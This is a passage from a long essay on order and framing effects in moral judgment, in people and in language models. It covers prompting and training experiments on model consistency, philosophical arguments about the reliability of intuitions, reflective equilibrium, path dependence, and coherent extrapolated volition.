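
Lee and colleagues think the order of the steps explains the difference. The two harmful prompts ask for a tentative answer at the start. If the model first answers "no" to a hard dilemma, its later reasoning may justify that answer. The two helpful prompts make the model consider what matters before it answers. In the medicine case, a principle about patients' needs leads to "no" in one version and "yes" in the other, so a model that starts from the principle should be less likely to give the same word in both.

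This is plausible, but their analysis of the reasoning gives it only limited support. They examined 517 cases in which a model had answered "no" twice and then reasoned step by step. The model became consistent in 270 of them, still answered "no" twice in 174 and switched to "yes" twice in 73. Its reasoning referred to moral principles or duties in 61%, 45% and 62% of these cases, respectively. Models that appealed to principles were thus less likely to stay with "no", but such appeals were about as common when models switched to the opposite bias as when they became consistent.

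The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tentative answer from the effect of the counterargument or imagined reversal that followed it. Researchers could test this with a prompt that asks for a tentative answer and then immediately for a final one. If omission bias still rose, early commitment would be the likely cause, and if it didn't, the cause would be in the later steps.

The reversal prompt resembles the instruction in the 2015 experiment to consider other descriptions of the case. That instruction did not detectably change order or framing effects in people. Asking the models to imagine the reversed default nearly doubled their omission bias and increased it in every model, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it rose from 6% to 68%. The experiments differ in important ways, since the people didn't have to give a tentative answer first and could choose which variants to imagine,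 and the researchers measured different biases. Still, neither result supports the idea that a judge can escape the influence of one version of a case by imagining another.

Seeing the other version of a problem may work better than imagining it. In a 2015 study, people who had just answered a disaster problem in one wording were less affected by the opposite wording in the next. Software can give a model both versions separately and compare the answers, as it could for position bias. This reveals contradictions the model might otherwise miss.

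### Rewarding a model for good arguments

A prompt changes how a model approaches a single question. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to make a lasting change by training a model to argue well about moral dilemmas. They expected a model that argued better to judge better too.

They used Gemma 4 4B, a small model, and trained it in four steps:

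1. A larger model extracted dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed.
2. The small model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics.
3. The same model compared every pair of the eight arguments, in both orders, and chose the better one. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
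4. Training made the model more likely to produce arguments like the winners. It adjusted only the visible answers, not the private reasoning that came before them.

The researchers then gave the model three tests that were not part of the training. The first presented ambiguous dilemmas with the options in both orders. The second used everyday advice posts, with each quarrel told once from each side. In the third, the model chose the moral of a fable from a list of five.

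| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing (scored by the model itself) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing (scored by a larger model) | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

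Training more than halved the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options. Some of this drop may have come from the model becoming more decisive, which would also make it change its verdict less often when asked the identical question again. The study doesn't report how often verdicts changed on identical repeats, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects reduced position bias.

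The other results are less encouraging. The model still sided with both parties to the same quarrel in 44% of cases. If either of them did something wrong, at least one of those verdicts must be mistaken. The model also became slightly more likely to accept the assumptions in a user's question. For example, if someone asks how to stop a partner seeing old friends and the model only offers tactics, it accepts the assumption that this is a reasonable aim.

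The two figures for accepting the user's framing differ widely because the larger model applied a much broader standard. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore trust only the direction of the change, which was the same for both scorers. The drop in accuracy on fables is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Finding the moral of a fable partly tests reading comprehension, so the drop is weaker evidence about how the model judges what someone should do.

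The paper's title contrasts consistency with validity, but the results also show that one kind of consistency need not bring another. The training left almost unchanged the model's tendency to side with whoever tells the story, which is itself a failure of consistency. It also made the model less consistent at judging arguments written by humans. When the model compared two of these arguments, its preference depended on their order in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards. A developer who tested only the order of options in moral dilemmas would have seen a clear improvement and missed both problems.

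#### What the model learned

The trained model wrote more like someone giving a verdict, with more uses of "must" and "should", fewer reasons introduced by "because" and fewer concessions introduced by "though". These changes appeared across all five ethical perspectives, so the model had learned a style rather than a moral theory. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured.

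De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for reaching verdicts leads it to rely on a premise that supports one, and the most readily available premise is the one in the user's question. They have not tested this. But two other versions of the training had similar results, one with invented dilemmas instead of literary ones and one that also adjusted the private reasoning. Both kept the improvement in order effects and agreed with the narrator about four percentage points more often than the main version did.

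Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt also made the original model's verdicts consistent across orders, without any training. The model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, and it sided with both parties in 26.8% of cases instead of 45.3%. But by its own scoring it accepted the user's framing in 29% of its replies, and it declared 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5. With four randomly chosen examples, it changed 4.3% of its verdicts and accepted the user's framing 81.4% of the time.

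The study also found that, on the advice posts, each additional 100 words of the trained model's private reasoning went with 48% higher odds of accepting the user's framing. The posts might again explain this, since some could both take longer to think about and contain more persuasive assumptions. But the original model showed no such link on the same posts, and neither did the version whose private reasoning had also been trained. Each version was trained only once, on one small model, so the link may not appear in another run or in the much larger models that people usually ask for advice.

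## How unreliable do these effects show moral judgment to be?

The published effects are large enough to cast doubt on quick verdicts about difficult cases such as Switch, but they don't show that moral judgment in general is unreliable. Philosophers disagree about how to turn a difference between two groups into an error rate, and about how high that rate must be before a judgment needs outside support.

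### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects, in the broad sense that includes order, to argue against moral intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that people can be justified in some moral beliefs whether or not they could infer them from anything else. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we need to confirm them by inference before we are justified in holding them.
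2. Where framing effects influence moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. So in those circumstances, we are not justified in our moral intuitions without such confirmation.

The first premise applies a familiar rule. Someone who knows their bathroom scales are often wrong, for example, shouldn't trust a reading without checking it another way. The second relies on the point that contrary verdicts on equivalent descriptions can't both be right. The third depends on the experiments, and anyone who has read about them will find the fourth hard to deny.

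McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues conclude that moral judgments can still be justified, but only with support from inference. This is a milder position than general scepticism about ethics.

Sinnott-Armstrong treats a 45% chance of error as clearly too high for a process to count as reliable, but he doesn't give an exact threshold.

### From percentages to error rates

In the 2015 experiment, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme with the "die" wording and 32% chose it with the "saved" wording. At least 47% would therefore answer differently under the two wordings.

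If exactly one answer is right, each of these people is wrong under one of the two wordings. They are therefore wrong half the time on average, so the average error rate for the whole group is at least 47% ÷ 2 = 23.5%.

The same calculation works for the equivalency ratings of Push and Switch, which were 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did. The gap is 21 points, so the average error is at least 10.5%.

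These bounds don't count changes in opposite directions that cancel out, so as many as 89% of the philosophers might have chosen a different programme under the other wording. The bounds also leave out people who give the same wrong answer under both wordings. If the risky programme is right for everyone, 21% are wrong with the "die" wording and 68% with the "saved" wording, an average of 44.5%. If the certain programme is right for everyone, the average is 55.5%.

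| | Disease and nuclear problems (philosophers) | Same score for Push and Switch (all respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving the answer in each version | 32% and 79% | 24% and 45% |
| Would answer differently, minimum | 47% | 21% |
| Would answer differently, maximum | 89% | 69% |
| Average error from changed answers, minimum | 23.5% | 10.5% |
| Average error if one answer is right for everyone, minimum | 44.5% | 34.5% |

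The error in the last row is almost as high as Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% for the disaster problems, but much of it may come from ordinary disagreement. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, gives an example from a large cross-cultural study. About 47% of participants thought free will is possible in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and 53% thought it isn't. Roughly half of them must be wrong, even if nothing about the presentation influenced anyone.

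All of these figures depend on the assumption that exactly one answer is right. This assumption is questionable for the disaster problems, because both programmes save the same number of people on average and either choice may be acceptable. It is more plausible for Push and Switch, since the two cases either are morally alike or aren't. But someone who thinks Push is slightly worse might still give both cases a 6, because the scale has only seven points. The figures also depend on the assumption that a changed answer isn't a reasonable response to the earlier case.

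### How many judgments change?

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too simple. Framing can influence a judgment without making it unreliable, since few philosophers think a justified belief must come from a perfectly reliable process. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, but they are usually justified in believing what they see. She therefore amends the second premise to say that intuitions are unreliable if framing is sufficiently likely to determine them. A frame determines someone's belief if changing only the frame would have led them to a contrary belief. The third premise must then say that, in many circumstances, framing is sufficiently likely to determine people's intuitions.

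Demaree-Cotton estimates how often order affects a judgment by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In one study, participants judged three versions of a case in which a man selling a car lies about a likely defect. The buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that 22% of these judgments depended on order and 78% did not. Across the published results that showed a significant effect, the share that did not depend on order averaged 80%. She is inclined to think that this is high enough for a belief to be justified unless there is some other reason to doubt it.

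McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups isn't the probability that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. They are right, because the difference is only the minimum value of that probability. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the average share of judgments that would have stayed the same under a different frame.

The share of people whose answers stay the same doesn't measure reliability. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that people can be consistently wrong. But if 20% of people change their answers, the changes alone imply an average error of only 10%, because each person who changes is right under one of the two frames. Demaree-Cotton's 80% therefore isn't comparable to the 55% reliability that Sinnott-Armstrong rejects.

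She also considers settings outside the laboratory, where several irrelevant influences may act at once. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. She knew of no research on whether such influences combine in this way.

Studies that give both versions to the same people can show who changes their mind. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

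#### The size of wording effects

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on positive and negative wording, with 49,564 participants. In the experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was d = 0.50. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, probably because journals are less likely to publish them. When the researchers added 93 hypothetical results to stand in for the missing studies, the estimate fell to d = 0.22.

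On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a d of 0.50 means that roughly 60% agree with one wording and 40% with the other. A d of 0.22 means roughly 55% and 45%. The changed answers then imply an average error of at least 10% in the first case and 5% in the second.

McDonald and colleagues say their evidence shows moral intuitions to be less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. Yet their uncorrected estimate is equivalent to a shift of about 20 percentage points, the same as her average, and their corrected estimate to about half that. The comparison is rough because most of her results concern order rather than wording, but the two sides seem to disagree more about how much unreliability is acceptable than about the size of the effects.

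The evidence is also less varied than you might expect from the number of experiments. About 85% of the effect sizes in the meta-analysis come from the disease problem or a modified version of it. If choosing a programme is different from making a moral judgment, as Demaree-Cotton holds, the meta-analysis contains little evidence about moral judgment.

How much unreliability is acceptable is partly a moral question. McDonald and colleagues argue that even a low error rate may be too high when mistaken judgments can end friendships or deepen political divisions. Demaree-Cotton grants that important beliefs may have to meet a higher standard, but thinks Sinnott-Armstrong must defend a standard above 80% reliability. Neither side has defended a specific threshold, so the experiments can't settle whether the amended argument succeeds.

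### Changes in the strength of a judgment

Andow is willing to concede that moral intuitions are reliable enough in their yes-or-no verdicts, but he worries that philosophers also rely on how strong an intuition is. Suppose John and Jane both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, they are likely to design very different benefits systems. Similarly, a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree that the man's death counts against pushing him and that saving five people counts in favour, but disagree about which matters more.

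A brief change in strength could have lasting effects. Andow imagines a student whose weekly climate justice class always follows one on reproductive ethics. If the earlier class makes certain objections in the climate class seem weaker, the student may dismiss them, write essays on other topics and later build a career on a position that would have seemed less attractive under a different timetable.

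His evidence is weaker than his argument. The largest effects he cites (d = 0.74 to 0.95) come from the study in which Wiegmann and colleagues presented five trolley cases in a row. But order also changed many yes-or-no verdicts in that study, so the figures don't isolate changes in strength. Push and Drop in the 2015 experiment are better examples, because their average ratings stayed on the "bad" side of the scale in both positions, but their shifts were much smaller.

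Andow suggests that philosophers could give every intuition equal weight, relying only on its direction and ignoring its strength. To break ties, they could survey how many people share each intuition, or look for an explanation that discredits one of them. He doubts that they could fully ignore strength, since people may weigh intuitions without noticing. Philosophers who did ignore it would also lose a clue about which verdicts to trust, since Wright's research suggests that people's more confident verdicts are less sensitive to order.

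### Stable intuitions that contradict each other

Knobe reviews evidence that external circumstances have surprisingly little influence on philosophical intuitions. Several well-known findings disappeared in larger studies:

- **Disgust:** across 51 studies with 5,102 participants, making people feel disgust had a tiny effect on their moral judgments (d = 0.11), which vanished after correction for unpublished results.
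- **A bitter drink:** a study of 57 people reported much harsher moral judgments after a disgusting drink, but a repeat with 1,137 people found no such effect.
- **The order of cases about knowledge:** an early study found that the previous case affected whether people thought a man with a hidden temperature sensor in his head knew the temperature. In a repeat with 1,626 people, the answers were almost the same whatever came before.

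These results weaken the third premise by shortening the list of irrelevant influences on moral judgment, but they don't undermine the trolley findings. Knobe accepts that order affects verdicts on trolley cases, but stresses that it does so only in certain kinds of case. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2023) call an earlier paper of Knobe's seriously mistaken, but that paper was about differences between groups of people, not order.

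Knobe treats effects of wording as a sign of inconsistency, not instability. Someone may think that the certain programme is better when the question mentions lives saved, that the risky one is better when it mentions deaths, and that the wording makes no difference. These three beliefs can't all be true, but as The Experimental Philosophy Blog notes, each could be stable, and the same person could hold them all at once. Wording also affects choices in many cultures, so the inconsistency itself seems stable.

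Sinnott-Armstrong's argument still stands despite this distinction, because a stable contradiction contains at least one mistake. But the distinction affects what people can do about the mistake. Someone who sees both wordings can notice that their judgments conflict, and philosophers have long experience of revising conflicting beliefs, whereas someone who reads Push and then Switch never finds out what they would have thought in the other order.

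### Difficult cases and ordinary ones

Trolley cases may exaggerate how unreliable moral judgment is. Philosophers invented them to make a reason to save lives conflict with a reason not to kill, and they kept discussing the cases that divided people. Estimating the reliability of moral judgment from these cases is like estimating a doctor's accuracy from only the patients whom colleagues found hardest to diagnose.

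When nearly everyone agrees under either presentation, switching between them can change few people's answers. If 98% of people condemn an act under one wording and 96% under another, the minimum error from changed answers is only 1%. Russ Shafer-Landau, an intuitionist, replied to Sinnott-Armstrong that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture a child. Demaree-Cotton also cites research outside ethics in which framing mattered less, or not at all, when people had strong attitudes or a personal stake. She expects the same for everyday moral judgments but says this needs testing.

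Hermann (2017) objects that a high overall error rate does not show that every moral belief needs confirmation. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that a belief shares the general error rate until there is a reason to put it in a safer class, and that such a reason is itself inferential support. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* argues that Sinnott-Armstrong relies on a dubious assumption about when evidence undermines a belief's justification.

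Demaree-Cotton makes the related point, which seems right, that removing a doubt about a belief isn't the same as providing a basis for it. Suppose a museum visitor hears that the lighting may distort colours, and then learns that it is normal. The visitor still believes that a vase is blue because it looks blue, not because the lighting is normal. Likewise, learning that framing effects are small could remove a reason to doubt an intuition without becoming the reason for holding it.

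A defence of everyday moral judgment doesn't protect an argument that depends on a verdict about a difficult case like Switch. Utilitarians and Kantians both condemn torturing a child for fun, so that verdict can't help anyone choose between their theories. Philosophers use cases like Push and Switch because the theories give different verdicts on them, and these are also the cases where order measurably affects judgments.

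An intuitionist could instead rely on judgments about what is morally relevant, such as that causing a death counts against an act. In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, Andow (2019) tested whether these judgments resist framing better than verdicts about permissibility, and presented the results as good news for such intuitionists. But judgments of relevance rarely settle a dilemma, since even people who would push the man can agree that his death counts against pushing him.

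### Does the argument spread to all judgment?

Horne and Livengood argue that the case against intuitions relies on too broad a principle, namely that sensitivity to order makes a judgment unreliable. On the only reading of this principle that they don't reject as simply false, it would also discredit perception, memory, testimony and deliberative reasoning, because order affects judgments in all of these areas too. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water, but nobody concludes from this that the sense of touch is worthless.

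The worry is serious for Sinnott-Armstrong's original second premise, which counts an intuition as unreliable if it is subject to any framing effect. It is less serious for Demaree-Cotton's amended version, because a common but small effect would not discredit perception or anything else. The amended argument succeeds only if the effects are large in ethics, so it depends on the error rates.

One could also reply that perception has independent checks. A thermometer shows when touch is misleading, and people have learned to allow for the mistake. Moral judgment has no similar instrument. This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about reasoning. Sinnott-Armstrong wants people to confirm their moral intuitions by inference, but if order also distorts their inferences, the confirmation may be no more reliable than the intuition.

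### How the inference differs for language models

Researchers can give a model both versions of a dilemma and count how often its verdict changes. On OMIT, the set of dilemmas with reversed defaults, Grok 4.3 gave contradictory verdicts 27% of the time. If each dilemma has one right outcome whatever the default, at least one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so the model's average error is at least 13.5%. When different people see each version, researchers can compare only the totals, and contradictions in opposite directions cancel out. Grok's totals differ by 3 points, which on their own would imply an average error of at least 1.5%.

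To measure how much of this error the default causes, researchers need to allow for how often the model's verdicts change at random. Users deciding whether to trust the model's advice don't need this correction, because a verdict that changes at random is no more trustworthy than one that changes with the wording.

The 47% for philosophers summarizes many people's answers to two similar problems, while the 27% for Grok summarizes one model's answers to many dilemmas. The figure for philosophers doesn't show whether all of them are somewhat sensitive to wording, or whether some always are and others never are. Demaree-Cotton regards this as an open question for people, and finds it more worrying if a minority are always affected. For Grok, researchers could repeat each dilemma to find out which verdicts are unstable and how unstable they are.

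Counting contradictions reveals only some of a model's mistakes. A model that always favoured the older of two patients would give the same verdict in either wording, so its minimum error by this method would be zero, however bad its advice. If a user asks in both wordings and gets conflicting answers, at least one is wrong, provided the question has a single right answer. If the answers agree, the user has ruled out one source of error, but the second answer doesn't independently confirm the first, because both come from the same model.

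## Can the conclusions of long moral reflection be trusted if single verdicts depend on order?

Moral philosophers seldom rest a theory on one verdict. They compare many cases, look for principles that fit them, and revise whatever doesn't fit. Order effects matter little to the final theory if they disappear during this process. If they survive, two equally careful people could end up with different moral theories because they met the same cases in a different order. The process would then be path-dependent, meaning that its end point depends on where it started or on the order of its steps.

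The experiments on order lasted minutes, so they can't show what happens over years of reflection. But we can work out what an early influence would need in order to last that long, and which checks would reveal it. Agreement among careful people is a weaker check than it seems.

### Reflective equilibrium

The usual name for this kind of reflection is reflective equilibrium. People adjust their particular judgments and their general principles to each other until the two cohere. According to *Reflective Equilibrium*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955 to explain how we justify rules of logic. We justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was harmless because people can revise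 either the rule or the inference when the two conflict.

John Rawls brought the method into ethics, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it dominant. He started from considered judgments, which people make without hesitation when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. These conditions exclude many sources of error, but not order effects. A calm, well-informed and disinterested philosopher can be confident that flipping the switch is wrong even though she reached that verdict only because she read Push first.

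Next, the philosopher looks for principles that explain her judgments. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she changes her initial judgments only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories about related subjects such as personal identity. She may then give up any of her initial judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument. In practice, everyone leaves some unexamined, and where they start may influence which ones.

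Philosophers disagree about how much weight the initial judgments should keep. Catherine Elgin holds that there is a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows for a complete conversion, for example to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. An order effect on the initial judgments can last longer if they keep more weight.

An early verdict can also determine which principle someone accepts, and that principle then affects later verdicts. Suppose a student reads Push first, judges Switch equally bad, and concludes that the Doctrine of the Double Effect explains nothing. A week later, she compares a pilot who bombs a factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, with a pilot who kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Had she accepted the doctrine, she would have had a reason to judge the second pilot more harshly. In the 2012 experiment, order changed philosophers'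 support for the doctrine, which seemed to show the first step of this process, but that result did not replicate in 2015.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Many people find each of these claims plausible:

- It is permissible to flip the switch in Switch.
- It is wrong to push the man in Push.
- Switch and Push do not differ in any way that matters morally.

Any two of the three claims can be true together, but not all three. A reasoner who considers them one at a time, and accepts each unless it contradicts what she has already accepted, will keep the first two and reject the last.

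| Claim she meets last | Claims she keeps | Her final view |
|---|---|---|
| The cases do not differ | Flipping is permissible, pushing is wrong | Some difference matters, such as the one in the Doctrine of the Double Effect |
| Pushing is wrong | Flipping is permissible, the cases do not differ | Pushing is permissible too, as many utilitarians think |
| Flipping is permissible | Pushing is wrong, the cases do not differ | Flipping the switch is wrong too, as Thomson came to think |

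All three final views are coherent, so she can't use coherence to decide which is right. Each view results from two of the six possible orders.

This reasoner is unusually stubborn because she never reconsiders a claim she has accepted. Suppose instead that when she notices the conflict, she gives up the claim she is least sure of. Out of 100, her confidence is 80 that pushing is wrong, 70 that flipping is permissible and 60 that the cases do not differ. She will then give up the claim that the cases do not differ, whatever order she considers the claims in.

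But people may become more confident in a claim after they have accepted it, because they have since defended it or drawn conclusions from it. The table shows which claim she gives up if acceptance adds 5, 15 or 25 points to her confidence in the two earlier claims:

| Points added | "Flipping is permissible" comes last | "Pushing is wrong" comes last | "The cases do not differ" comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
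| 5 | The cases do not differ | The cases do not differ | The cases do not differ |
| 15 | Flipping is permissible | The cases do not differ | The cases do not differ |
| 25 | Flipping is permissible | Pushing is wrong | The cases do not differ |

With 5 points, order makes no difference. With 15, it changes her verdict on Switch but not on Push, much as in the experiments. With 25, she is back to three different views. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute about long reflection. Reflection will remove the path dependence if the added confidence fades as people re-examine their views, but will make it worse if that confidence grows as they build on those views.

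### Did order shape a whole field's opinion?

If the order of cases can influence one person's reflection, it could also influence a profession whose members all read the same articles. Otsuka raised this possibility about Thomson's Loop case, in which the side-track curves back to the main line.

Thomson used Loop to challenge the Doctrine of the Double Effect because turning the trolley may seem permissible even though saving the five requires the one person's body. If philosophers judge it permissible only because they considered Loop alongside Switch, the challenge is much weaker.

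In the discussion below *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Otsuka cites the show of hands in his lecture class and Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, in which respondents split evenly over a case very similar to Loop. Hauser counted only the first case each person saw, so nothing earlier in the test could have influenced the answers. Otsuka presumes that many of these respondents had never come across the philosophical debate.

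An even split among the public doesn't show that order explains the philosophers' view, since good arguments may have persuaded them. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (2011) provides more direct support, since it found that intuitions about Loop vary with the context in which people consider the case. The conjecture depends on this, but also on the influence lasting through years of professional debate.

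Schwitzgebel and Cushman's preliminary look at published papers found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion. This is weak evidence against Otsuka's conjecture, which is about the order in which authors first encountered the cases, because authors choose the order in a paper after they have made up their minds. If nearly all of them first encountered Loop through Thomson, there is also little variation to study. A better test would compare philosophers whose teachers introduced the cases in different orders.

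Thomson's change of mind about Switch raises a similar question. In the same discussion, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci reports that he gave people Switch and a later version by Thomson that adds the option of self-sacrifice. When people read the self-sacrifice version first, the usual intuition that it is permissible to flip the switch disappeared. Philosophers who learned the trolley problem before 2008 had years to get used to approving of flipping the switch before they read this version, while today's students can read both in the same week.

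### The case that early influence persists

The order in which someone read two stories is no evidence about whether killing is wrong. If a philosopher would have reached a different theory by considering the same cases in a different order, she seems to have no reason to trust the theory she has. In the three-claim example, at most one of the final views is right, so a stubborn reasoner who considers the claims in a random order will be right at most a third of the time, however coherent her view is.

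A philosopher can't answer this worry by pointing to her arguments. If she had considered the cases in a different order, she would have had a different view and would probably have found arguments for that one. Someone who has defended a view for thirty years also has more to lose by giving it up, and has practised answering objections to it.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, provide the most detailed support for this position. They begin with someone who thinks that we should maximise average well-being, and who then hears that eugenics could achieve this. The conclusion seems wrong to her. She could respond in four ways:

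- ignore the intuition and keep the principle;
- put the case aside and return to it later;
- change the principle;
- become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit the principle.

The method doesn't specify whether to ignore the intuition or change the principle when the two conflict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who start from the same point and have considered the same cases. At their first conflict, Tweedledee ignores his intuition and Tweedledum changes his principle. Both are applying the method correctly, but they may reach different conclusions as a result.

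To find out how much such choices matter, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a computer simulation in which each agent adjusts a rule as it meets new cases. They guaranteed that every agent would reach its own equilibrium, and made other assumptions that favour the method. The agents still tended to diverge, and could reach different equilibria even when they shared intuitions, initial rules and ways of handling conflicts. Different starting points, which other philosophers had blamed for such divergence, were therefore not its only cause in the simulation.

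The simulation shows what the method allows, which may differ from what people do. Its agents never talked to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that interaction probably explains much of the agreement in real communities. Its agents also met cases one at a time. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, model a reasoner who has every relevant sentence available from the start. The reasoner alternates between two steps:

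1. Keep the current commitments fixed and find the theory that best balances fit with them against simplicity and scope.
2. Keep that theory fixed and find the commitments that best balance fit with it against closeness to the initial commitments.

The process stops when neither the theory nor the commitments change. It doesn't take cases in sequence, so order can't affect it directly. Order can still affect the initial commitments, which continue to matter because the second step rewards staying close to them.

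In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel writes that reflective equilibrium has long faced the objection that it ties people too closely to the views they started with. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram (2014) asks what people can turn to if criticism from within their own outlook is not enough. For order effects, it would have to be something the original order did not influence, such as a critic who learned the cases in a different order.

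### The case that reflection washes it out

Defenders of reflection can reply that a few minutes with a questionnaire are no substitute for years of work on the same cases. Over those years, a philosopher also reads critics who think her whole approach is mistaken and who have a strong incentive to point out any verdict she holds for no good reason.

Horne and Livengood doubt that a single pair of cases in an experiment has a lasting effect on philosophers' beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agrees. Thomson gave up a verdict that she had helped to make famous, which suggests that philosophers can abandon their early views.

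There is also a mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose order leaves one person with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a principle and another with odds of 1 to 4. Both then learn of ten further considerations, each of which doubles the odds that the principle is true. Their odds become 4,096 to 1 and 256 to 1, so both are more than 99% confident in it. Order still makes one person's odds 16 times the other's, but it no longer affects whether they believe the principle.

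This works only if the considerations are independent and both people interpret them in the same way. Suppose the person who began sceptical sees each consideration as irrelevant. Her odds stay at 1 to 4, and she ends up 20% confident while the other person is almost certain. In ethics, the further considerations are often verdicts on more cases, and a person's existing principles can influence those verdicts, so there is a real danger that the two people will not converge.

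The direct evidence doesn't favour the optimists either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reduction in order effects from a forced delay, familiarity, a prior stable opinion or self-reported expertise, although some of these tests could have missed a moderate benefit. Rickless suggested that philosophers should treat survey answers as only the first input to reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel largely agreed, but thought it "too sanguine" to assume that enough reflection would put everything right. He seems to be right, because the optimists have described a process that could remove order effects but haven't shown that it does.

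### The case that several end points are acceptable

If some or all moral questions have no single right answer, different end points may not be the problem that both positions take them to be.

People accept path dependence in other parts of life. Someone who happens to meet a musician at twenty may come to value music above almost everything, and would have valued something else after a different meeting, but few people would call either life a mistake. Moral values could be similar, in that two people might reflect carefully and still give different weight to loyalty and impartial concern for strangers, without either having overlooked anything.

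On the strongest version of this view, reflection may still exclude far more than it leaves open. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the idea that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. He thinks the order in which someone learns things could affect what they end up valuing, even if they eventually learn everything. But he also points out that many possible idealised selves could all reject some options, such as torturing cats, while disagreeing about what is best.

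This position fits some moral questions better than others. It is fairly easy to accept that two people may give different amounts to charity or care about different causes. It is harder to accept that someone may kill the person on the side-track because the order of a syllabus led them to approve of it. The person on the side-track has an interest in whether the killing is justified, and might reasonably want an answer that doesn't depend on which case someone read first.

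How people react to learning what led them to a view also matters. Someone who learns that her love of music began with a chance meeting will probably go on loving music. But a philosopher who learns that she approves of flipping the switch only because she read that case before Push may feel that something has gone wrong, because by her own standards the order was not a reason to approve. She may feel this even if she doesn't believe in a single moral truth.

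One useful test is to ask people whether they still endorse their view once they know how they came to hold it. The test is easy to pass, so a failure is more informative than a pass. As Carlsmith notes, almost any process that gives people new values can also make them approve of that process. Converts, for example, tend to be glad they converted.

### Proposals that rely on extended reflection

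Some proposals for the long-term future would rely on idealised or very long reflection to decide what humanity should aim for. Path dependence matters more in these proposals than in a philosopher's article, because their conclusions could be hard to reverse.

#### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an extremely powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together", and should act where these extrapolated wishes converged. It would do this instead of following people's current wishes or a list of moral rules. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes people who knew everything the AI knew and could consider all the arguments.

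A requirement to consider all the arguments doesn't specify an order. Yudkowsky anticipated the general problem. He uses "spread" for cases in which an extrapolated wish is random or unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases in which it contradicts itself. If different orders led a person to different conclusions about Switch, that would count as spread. When there is too much spread and muddle, he says, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

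He also sets a lower standard for preventing things than for bringing them about. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. This is a sensible response to path dependence because it limits the harm from a conclusion that came from an unlucky order.

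A majority vote among the extrapolations would not work, because it would bring back the contradiction that each extrapolation had resolved. Suppose the AI extrapolates a person in all six orders of the three claims and counts how often each claim survives. Each survives in four of the six, so a majority of the extrapolations accept that flipping is permissible, that pushing is wrong and that the cases do not differ. Yudkowsky says that coherence is not a simple majority vote. In his system, strong disagreement would count against acting on any of the three claims.

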